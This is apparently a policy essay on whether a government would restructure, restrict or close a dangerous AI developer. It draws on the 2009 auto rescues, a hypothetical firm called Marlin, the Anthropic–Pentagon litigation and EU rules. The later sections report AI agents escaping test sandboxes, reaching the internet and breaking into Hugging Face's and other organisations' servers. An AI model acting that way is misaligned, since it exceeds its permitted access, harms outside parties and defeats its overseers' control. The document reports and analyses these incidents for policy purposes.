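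The government could have made a safety review a condition of its loans, as it did with limits on executives' pay, and let it run after July 2009, when the new company had money and the urgency had passed. Valukas needed more than two and a half months, even though he already knew which part to investigate. Holding up the bankruptcy for that long would have cost over $9 billion at the court's figure of $125 million a day. An investigator with access to the legal department's crash files would have had a good chance of finding the trooper's report.

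The lack of a safety condition therefore mattered more than the government's hands-off policy. The regulator imposed outside supervision of GM's recalls in 2014, and prosecutors did so in 2015, both after the government had sold its shares.

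## What would a forced restructuring of a dangerous AI firm involve?

Like the US government at GM and Chrysler in 2009, a government restructuring a dangerous AI firm would have to gain power over the firm, replace its leaders, separate out the part worth keeping, keep customers served and eventually return the firm to private owners. Some of these steps would be harder than in 2009, because a dangerous AI firm may be profitable, and its most dangerous asset may be the product its customers pay for.

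### Closing the firm, withdrawing a model or restructuring

An AI developer's main product is a model, a program that writes text or computer code, answers questions and increasingly carries out tasks by itself. A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts while training the model on vast amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training and running models takes specialised chips, data centres and electricity, and many developers rent some of this computing capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon.

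Marlin, a hypothetical AI developer, has two models. The main one brings in $400 million a month, and an older, weaker one brings in $100 million. Marlin spends $400 million a month, leaving a monthly profit of $100 million, and has $1.2 billion in the bank. Hospitals use its models to write up patients' notes, banks to check payments, and software firms to write code. The government then learns that the main model can show an unskilled user how to break into a power company's computers, and that Marlin's managers knew this when they released it. The government could respond in three ways.

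- A shutdown ends Marlin's operations. Hospitals and banks lose both models, and somebody has to decide what happens to the weights.
- Withdrawing the main model takes one product off the market. Marlin keeps its managers, its staff and the weights, and can train a stronger model next year.
- A forced restructuring changes Marlin's leaders, owners, structure or operations while it goes on serving customers.

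The US government has already done something close to withdrawing a model. In mid-2026 it ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had developed and released to the public, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The restriction covered one model and left the company's managers and owners in place.

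### The Defense Production Act

In 2009 the government had power over GM because GM needed another loan. Marlin doesn't need a loan, so the government would have to find another source of power. The best evidence on what US law allows comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk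 and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model, whereas a government facing a dangerous firm would want more. But the legal tools are the same, and several of them came before judges in the dispute.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that its powers vary in reach and in how well established they are. Presidents routinely use it to move the government's orders to the front of a company's queue. The Act also lets them make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions they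 think national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the government had an arguable case for demanding the existing Claude on new contract terms, because the allocation power is broad. He thought it had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude, since a retrained model looks like a new product. By default, companies may turn down orders for products they don't supply. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a company's choices about how its model behaves may count as expression.

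The Act fits Marlin's case poorly, because it is usually used to make companies supply something and the government wants Marlin to stop. Officials might argue that the allocation power lets them restrict the main model to approved customers, much as the government rationed copper and aluminium in the 1950s. If they wanted Marlin to train the hacking skills out of the model, they would face the same objection about new products. The Act would also have to be in force, and when Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended it only through September 2026.

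Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a court ruling if the company would rather give in than fight. Rick Wagoner left GM, which had no other lender, when the government asked him to. Anthropic had other customers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms two days after the ultimatum. The government apparently gave up the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

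### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

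The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic.

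The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act refers to the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that this covers suppliers who mean no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found the government's evidence persuasive. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and got refusals, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The firm advises businesses that rely on Anthropic's models, so it has a reason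 to stress the costs of the ruling.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

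The Pentagon can currently order its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work. A contractor has to act only when an official tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California court's injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with the company.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes the best argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which the California court agreed it could do, but not a reason to make contractors stop using Claude for work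 unrelated to the military.

The appeals court's reading could make the designation easier to use against a firm like Marlin, since the government would not have to prove that Marlin intended harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a tool meant for hostile suppliers could now be used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. But the law protects the government's own systems, so a designation would remove Marlin's main model from defence contracts while anyone else could still use it to attack a power company.

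### Procurement, the EU and the White House accord

The government can also use its power as a customer without calling any company a risk. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term within 180 days, and Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A government could instead use contracts to demand more caution. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would forbid federal agencies to run the most advanced models on their systems unless the models had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In either case, a company can decline the contract and sell to everyone else. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years.

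The European Union has the clearest power over the model itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Marlin earns $6 billion a year, so its fine could reach $180 million, less than two months' profit. The Commission cannot use Article 93 to dismiss Marlin's managers or take its shares, and a withdrawal would protect only the European market.

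The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these instruments. Six technology companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that no new law or real enforcement had followed by the end of November. An auditor might have discovered what Marlin's managers knew, but the accord gives nobody the power to act on such a discovery.

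The question is which of these measures would hurt Marlin enough to make it accept new leaders. Suppose that each month US agencies pay Marlin $20 million, contractors pay it $150 million, of which $30 million is for government work, and European customers pay it $100 million for the main model. The table gives monthly amounts in millions of dollars, assuming that Marlin's costs stay at $400 million and nobody switches to the older model.

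| Measure | Revenue | Profit or loss | Legal position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | +100 | |
| US agencies stop buying | 480 | +80 | Lawful, since the government may choose its suppliers |
| Contractors also drop Marlin from government work | 450 | +50 | Upheld for Pentagon contracts, with a rehearing sought |
| Contractors end all business with Marlin | 330 | −70 | Struck down in August |
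| The EU withdraws the main model | 400 | 0 | Available since August |
| All sales of the main model stop | 100 | −300 | No settled authority in the US |

Marlin would still be profitable after every American measure the courts had allowed. If contractors ended all business with it, its cash would last about 17 months, long enough to win in court. Only a complete ban on selling the main model would use up its cash in four months and put it in a position like GM's.

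The table leaves out Marlin's dependence on investors, which could make it much weaker than its accounts suggest. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI developer, writes that such companies have promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity and count on investors to pay for it. A public fight with the government would make investors nervous, and the company might run short of money before the government had cancelled any contracts. If Marlin had promised to spend $3 billion on computing capacity next year, its profits and the $1.2 billion it has in the bank would not cover the bill. The government could then lend it the difference and attach conditions, as it did with GM.

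### Replacing the leaders and taking control

None of these instruments lets a government choose a company's directors. In 2009 the Treasury gained that right by becoming GM's main owner, and the old owners had little reason to resist because their shares were worth little. At a profitable AI firm the shares may be worth a great deal. jhallard puts the leading developers' valuations at about 25 times their yearly revenue. At that multiple, Marlin would be worth $150 billion, three times what the Treasury put into GM.

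That price would fall once the public learned about the main model, but Marlin's shareholders could still point to billions of dollars in losses, unlike the Indiana pension funds in the Chrysler case. If the government took the company, the Constitution would entitle them to fair compensation. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026), but a small stake bought or given voluntarily would not let the government dismiss anyone.

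A settlement with prosecutors is a more realistic route. GM was solvent in 2015 when it accepted an outside monitor to settle the criminal case over its ignition switch. Marlin's managers knew about the hacking risk, and if they had lied about it to customers or regulators, prosecutors could offer a similar agreement that also required a new chief executive and outside evaluators inside the company. Such a deal needs evidence of a crime and takes time. GM's came 19 months after the first recall.

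New leaders would help only if the old ones' decisions were the problem. At Marlin those decisions were part of the problem, since another chief executive might have held the model back. But jhallard points out that a government can install new leaders but can't make researchers stay or work hard, and thinks control through the board is unusually likely to wreck the company's ability to build leading models.

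### Why the dangerous part is hard to separate

In 2009 the new companies could take the assets they wanted, because a factory, a brand and a dealer's contract are separate. An AI firm's dangers can lie in several places, and some are easier to leave behind than others. The California court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. The table applies the same layers to Marlin and adds how its staff make decisions.

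| Where the danger lies | Remedy | Could a new company leave it behind? |
|---|---|---|
| The usage policy allows harmful uses | Write new contracts | Yes |
| The safeguards miss harmful requests | Build better ones and limit who gets access | Mostly, if users cannot get around them |
| The model has dangerous abilities | Retrain or withdraw it | Only by giving up the main product |
| Staff ignore or hide risks | Change managers, incentives and outside checks | Not if the same people move across |

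If Marlin's problem were its safeguards, the government would have little need for a new company. It could require better safeguards and restrict the model to customers it trusts. Anthropic chose a similar restriction for Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

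The harder case is a danger in the weights themselves. Suppose a new company buys Marlin's brand, its contracts and its older model, and the old company keeps the main model and never sells it again. Half of the main model's customers, by revenue, accept the older model at half the price, which brings in $100 million a month. The older model's existing customers bring in another $100 million. Even if the new company cuts its costs to $300 million a month, it loses $100 million a month, and Marlin's savings would last a year. By removing the danger, the government would have turned a profitable firm into one that needs a rescue. The government would have to fund that rescue, which would give it a lender's power over the company.

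The separation might also fail because weights are easy to copy. New GM did not have the plants that old GM kept, but old Marlin could hand over its files while an employee, a cloud company or a thief still had a copy. Deleting one copy does not prove that there are no others. The developer may also be unable to access some copies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. A developer in that position could not take the model back without its customer's help.

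Deleting every copy of a dangerous model would still leave the people who know how to make another. jhallard argues that much of the most valuable knowledge at AI companies is tacit, so nobody can seize or transfer it. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the best researchers are already rich. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces a company to make its model stop refusing military work. A few senior safety researchers leave within a month, other work slows down, and investors and customers lose confidence. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer makes leading models.

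That outcome is less of a failure for a government that wants to remove a danger than it is in jhallard's scenario, because a weaker Marlin would be safer. But Marlin's researchers could join a rival or found a new company and train a similar model there, whereas autoworkers laid off in 2009 could not take the assembly line with them. The danger might therefore move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

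How many people leave probably depends on what the government asks for. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, even though their employers compete with it. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Staff like these might welcome a restructuring that made Marlin more careful, while colleagues who joined to build the strongest possible model would have more reason to leave. jhallard expects companies to need fewer researchers as they automate their own work. A government could more easily control a firm that depends on 15 executives than one that depends on 200 researchers.

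### Keeping customers served

Unlike Chrysler's dealers, Marlin has no inventory to sell during a stoppage. If its servers stop, a hospital will within seconds lose the program that writes its notes.

The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it is hard to stop using a model quickly. Just after calling Anthropic a threat to national security, it gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude and required the company to keep providing it in the meantime. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A hospital has fewer technical staff than the Pentagon and would probably need at least as long.

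A government restructuring Marlin would have three ways to protect its customers, and it could combine them.

- It could have the new company move everyone to the older model. This is quick, but some tasks would be beyond it.
- It could let approved customers, such as hospitals, keep the main model under close monitoring while they looked for a replacement. This would leave the danger in place for some months, although a hospital's note-taking program is an unlikely source of attacks on power companies.
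- It could help customers move to Marlin's rivals, as many of Chrysler's buyers would have moved to GM and Ford.

Moving customers to rivals depends on computing capacity. Suppose Marlin runs its main model on 80,000 chips, and its rivals have 30,000 to spare. If all the customers left at once, the rivals would be 50,000 chips short and would have to turn many away. Marlin's data centres would have enough unused chips to fill the gap. The government could ask Marlin or its cloud provider to rent them to the rivals, or could try to order it under the Defense Production Act's power to allocate facilities. Using the Act this way would be closer to its original purpose than using it to restrict a model. jhallard thinks another developer could take over existing capacity within weeks, if it had the staff to set it up.

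This would keep Marlin's service running without saving the firm, which weakens the case for restructuring it. The approach works best when the rivals' models are safe. jhallard writes that the leading developers overtake one another within weeks, so a rival could soon release a model with the same hacking skills.

### Returning the firm to private owners

The Treasury took more than four years to sell all of its GM shares. GM's factories were still useful after that long, but an AI model would not be. A government that kept Marlin for four years and trained nothing new would have very little to sell. To keep the company valuable, the government would have to approve new and stronger models, so it would be producing the kind of product it had stepped in to control.

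Public ownership would also give the government conflicting interests. Anyone hoping to recover taxpayers' money would want Marlin's models to sell well. The military might want them with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude. At GM, the government wanted to restore the business, but that did not lead it to look for the ignition defect.

Conditions that last beyond the sale, like Chrysler's commitment to maintain production in the United States, could reduce this problem. The government could keep a "golden share" in Marlin, which would let it veto certain decisions, such as releasing a model that failed a safety test. It could also require outside evaluators to stay in the company. A buyer would pay less for Marlin on these terms, but the danger would not automatically return with private ownership.

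### Proposals for staged control and public ownership

The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control step by step through contracts, rules, reviews and stakes, without outright ownership, which it calls "soft nationalization." The first stage is visibility, in which the government learns what developers are building. An executive order in June 2026 moved in this direction by letting developers choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The next stage is permission, in which the government has a say over risky training and releases. The last is integration, with secret government projects and priority access to computing capacity. The government would seriously consider taking a company over only if all of this failed, or after a crisis.

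The article lists four events that could push the government further: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The Fable 5 restriction fits this account, since the government sought control over a release without changing the company's ownership. It also fits a simpler account, in which officials improvise after each scare. The article itself describes cloud companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies and the White House making up the process as they went along.

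*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes full public ownership, with the companies split in two. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres as they run water and power. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who wanted more could leave. The plan is for companies that have failed financially, as GM and Chrysler had in 2009, so it would not apply to a profitable firm like Marlin. Lower pay would probably speed up the departures that jhallard describes.

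Others would act because of the danger itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. Thierer (R Street Institute, 2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that every big change in information technology has brought calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety and security. That history is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

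The companies want rules more than new owners. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's June proposal would require a federal evaluation before the most advanced models go on sale, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, and developers would keep the final decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects that Amodei's rules would suit giant companies and burden small ones. The blocking power Amodei suggested would have stopped Marlin's main model, but it would not settle who should run Marlin afterwards.

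### Is there a resolution plan for an AI firm?

American regulators already have a procedure for taking over failed banks, which lawyers call resolution. Large banks must give regulators a "living will", a plan for winding them down without wrecking the economy. When an ordinary bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take control, dismiss the managers and move the accounts to a temporary "bridge bank", so that customers can still get at their money. In 2009 the Treasury had no such procedure for carmakers and improvised one from loans and bankruptcy law.

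Schneier and Sanders come close to a resolution plan, because they say how they would divide the companies and who would run each part. The Cairo Review also describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as an early sign of contingency planning. The bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far more capable than people. A plan for Marlin would have to cover more than either of these.

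- It would need a trigger based on danger, such as a failed safety test, since Marlin's accounts look healthy.
- It would have to name the official who decides, which nobody had done before the Fable 5 dispute.
- Marlin would have to keep a record of every copy of its weights, including those on customers' and cloud companies' computers.
- An older model would have to be ready to take over, with contracts that let customers move to it or to a rival.
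- Somebody would have to commit money beforehand, because withdrawing the main model would cost Marlin most of its revenue.
- Key staff would need a reason to stay, such as bonuses paid only after the transfer.

Congress would have to write most of this into law. The living wills are a precedent for making companies plan their own break-up, but bank regulators can also take over a bank that ignores their orders. Unless regulators had a similar power over AI developers, Marlin could file its plan and then refuse to carry it out.

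## Is restructuring likelier than shutdown?

By December 2026 the US government had not closed a leading AI developer or forced one to replace its owners or chief executive. It had restricted models, cut off contracts and, in other industries, taken shares in companies. Any forecast has to rely on these milder interventions and on the 2009 rescues.

The claim is that a government that judges a widely used AI firm dangerous is more likely to take control of it and restructure it than to close it. This leaves out a third outcome, in which the government does neither. Suppose governments judge 100 such firms dangerous, restructure 8, close 2, and only restrict or supervise the other 90. The claim would be true, because restructuring is four times as common as closure, but anyone who predicted restructuring every time would be wrong 92 times.

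The claim also depends on how much change counts as a restructuring. A narrow definition requires the state to change the firm's leaders or owners, as it did at GM. A broad definition also includes new ways of working imposed by the state, such as a court order to test models in a more secure environment. Taking one product off the market, as in the Fable 5 dispute, is neither a restructuring nor a shutdown.

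### Which conditions of 2009 hold for AI firms?

Five conditions pushed the government toward restructuring the carmakers. Only one of them clearly holds for the leading AI developers.

| Condition | GM and Chrysler, 2009 | Leading AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers and suppliers depend on the firm | Yes, especially at GM | Yes |
| The firm needs public money | Yes | No |
| No private lender or buyer will step in | Yes | No, investors are still paying |
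| A legal process is ready | Yes, Chapter 11 | No |
| Officials think they can cure the fault | Yes | Disputed |

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, though the company was then arguing against the model's withdrawal. Governments depend on the industry too. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

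But one carmaker's failure threatened the others, whereas an AI developer's failure could help its rivals. Ford wanted GM to survive because they shared suppliers. If Marlin, the invented AI developer, closed, its rivals would not run out of parts, and they could rent the chips it had been using. The closure would instead hurt Marlin's customers, its investors, and the cloud companies counting on its orders.

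Many AI developers lose a lot of money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic, however, was on pace for its first profitable quarter. The developers' losses did not give the government a lender's power, because investors were still willing to cover them. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

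Chapter 11 does little against a firm that can pay its debts. The measures American courts had upheld against Anthropic would leave Marlin profitable.

The faults of a dangerous AI firm are also harder to identify. The auto task force could list GM's: too much debt, too many plants and dealers, and high labour costs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta is right, new managers might fix the problem, but replacing one company's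 managers would not be enough if other labs have it too.

### Why restructuring might still be likelier

Closing a widely used AI firm would immediately hurt its customers and investors, and voters would know whom to blame. Replacing its directors would disrupt very few people. A similar calculation helped save Chrysler, and it would apply even to an AI firm that was not short of money.

The US government has also gained power over firms that don't need a rescue. When Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, President Trump campaigned against the deal. Nippon Steel eventually agreed to let the administration name a board member and have the final say over idling plants, cutting production and moving jobs overseas, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Reuters report. These powers resemble the Treasury's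 conditions for GM and Chrysler, but the government got them by threatening to block a sale.

Suppose a foreign company offers to buy Marlin. Officials could approve the sale on condition that outside evaluators work inside Marlin and that the government can veto the release of any model that fails a safety test. Marlin's shareholders would get a good price, so they would have little reason to sue. But officials can use this method only when the firm asks them for something, such as approval of a sale.

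Export permission could work in a similar way. The administration let Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sell one type of chip to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. An AI developer with many foreign customers might accept safety conditions to keep selling to them. But so far the government has used these bargains for jobs, money and trade, never in response to a dangerous product.

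### Would government stakes lead to control?

By late October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals that gave it shares in private companies or warrants to get shares later, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, puts the cost at around $30 billion. Analysts say the legal authority for some of these deals is untested.

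The government's largest stake in a chipmaker is the 9.9 percent of Intel it bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value later reached $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion. Trump had first called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, but the deal that followed was an investment that gave the government no seat on the board.

Several people have proposed similar stakes in AI developers, for different reasons.

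- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea that each leading AI company should give 5 percent of its shares to a US sovereign fund. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, attributes this to the Financial Times. Altman's plan is supposed to let the public share in the industry's growth.
- **Senator Bernie Sanders** introduced a bill in June for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, which they would pay in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and use them to give Americans dividends, votes and seats on the boards.
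- **Trump** said in June that stakes would make the companies "a partnership in this revolution". He later told TIME that he might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic but flatly ruled out nationalising the leading labs, according to Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

At OpenAI's hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, more than the Treasury put into GM, but it would give the government only 5 percent of the votes. Under Sanders's bill, a fund could end up with close to half of a company's shares, which would probably let it choose most of the directors. He wants to spread the profits, but a later government could use the same votes to make the company more careful.

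David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders bill because he thought nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and government and could end in Chinese-style surveillance of citizens. His objection applies much less to a small stake without board votes. But with such a stake, the government would profit from the firm's growth without being able to make it safer.

A larger federal stake in an AI developer is therefore quite likely, but it would probably be an investment. Counting it as a forced restructuring would overstate the evidence that a dangerous AI firm would be restructured rather than shut down.

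### Rescuing a firm is different from making it safe

Under Altman's proposal, the companies would give the shares away, and in 2026 investors had not abandoned the companies. Lichtenberg calls government stakes in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", but this does not fit the proposal. It would be fair if the government paid cash for shares in a firm that investors had abandoned.

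The word "bailout" also obscures the difference between rescuing a failing firm and controlling a dangerous one. A firm that has run out of money asks for help, so the government can attach conditions, but a dangerous firm with plenty of money will probably resist. Marlin could be out of money, dangerous, or both.

| | Marlin has plenty of money | Marlin is running out of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Its models are safe** | The government has no reason to step in | The government can rescue it or let it fail, as with Chrysler |
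| **Its models are dangerous** | The government has a reason to act but little power | The government has a reason to act and a lender's power |

A restructuring like GM's is most likely when Marlin is both dangerous and short of money. The danger can cause the shortage. If Marlin's main model helped someone black out a city, investors might refuse to fund its next data centre, and within months Marlin might need a loan from the government it had been able to ignore.

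A rescue could also make the danger worse. Suppose the government lends Marlin $3 billion on the sole condition that it return to profit. Its managers would have good reason to release stronger models sooner. Officials would be reading Marlin's accounts and could miss the danger, just as the task force read GM's accounts and found no reason there to ask about a defective ignition switch.

### What happened at Nvidia

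In November 2026 the White House intervened directly to get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated. Huang, a co-founder, had lost his post after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the board first rejected his offer to return. Trump argued for him at a press conference on 20 November and sent senior officials to persuade the directors over the weekend. The board took Huang back on Monday.

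The White House confirmed Trump's role in Huang's reinstatement. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Nvidia's statement that "input from senior levels" of the government had made the board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Federal authorities were still investigating the alleged Chinese operation.

The government got what it wanted from Nvidia in a few days, although it held no majority of the shares and had lent the company nothing. This is only weak evidence that officials could also push out the head of an AI developer, because Trump was asking for something that Nvidia's shareholders wanted. The shares rose more than 31 percent that Monday to close at $165.05. Officials who wanted a board to dismiss a successful founder would be asking the directors to accept a loss. GM's directors had much less to lose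 when Rick Wagoner left, because the company needed another loan to survive.

Aides told Haberman, Swan and colleagues, in *Trump backed Huang despite spy allegations*, that Trump supported Huang because he saw Nvidia as essentially too big to fail and worried that removing Huang could make markets fall sharply. Advisers had warned Trump at least twice about the relationship, and he took no action. In 2009 the government removed GM's chief executive as part of rescuing a company the economy depended on, whereas in 2026 dependence on Nvidia was a reason to keep its chief executive and play down the risk.

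This could also happen with an AI developer. The claim assumes that the government has judged a firm dangerous, but a government that relies on the firm may avoid making that judgement. Nvidia is only one case, however, and Trump and Huang were close. Leading Republicans in Congress objected to Huang's return, so another president might well have let him go.

### Could a government close a firm that rivals can replace?

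About half of Obama's advisers would have let Chrysler fail, partly because many of its buyers would have turned to GM and Ford. The same reasoning could apply to an AI firm if its rivals had enough computing capacity. Marlin's rivals have too few spare chips to take all of its customers at once. But Tern, a smaller invented developer, uses only 10,000 chips, and the rivals have 30,000 to spare, so all of Tern's customers could move.

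Closing Tern might also be safer than restructuring it. The government would not have to run an AI company, find honest managers for it or decide when to sell it. And since Tern is small, its closure would not disrupt the stock market.

Closure is much less likely than in 2009, even for Tern, because ordering a company to close is politically harder than letting it fail. Obama could have let Chrysler fail by refusing to lend it more money. Tern can pay its bills, so officials would have to order it to stop, find a law that allows the order, defend it in court and perhaps compensate the shareholders.

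Closing a firm also reduces the danger only if its rivals are safer. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The models had used weak passwords or unprotected access points, not newly discovered flaws, so these cases were less alarming than OpenAI's. But a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic would have moved to a firm with a related problem.

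The Fable 5 order is the closest the US government has come to closing an AI company. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could not separate these users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Officials then let some companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the remaining restrictions after more than two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Officials treated the model as a product to check and put back on sale, and there is no sign that they considered closing the company.

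### What followed the Hugging Face breach

A less dramatic forecast is that dangerous firms will pause, repair what they can and carry on under light supervision. Most of what happened after the Hugging Face breach supports this forecast.

The attack began during an internal OpenAI test on 9 July. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the software around its test environment, got onto the internet and reached Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and called it "unprecedented".

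OpenAI took the largest steps itself. In August it paused its most advanced training and moved resources into safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the breach and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

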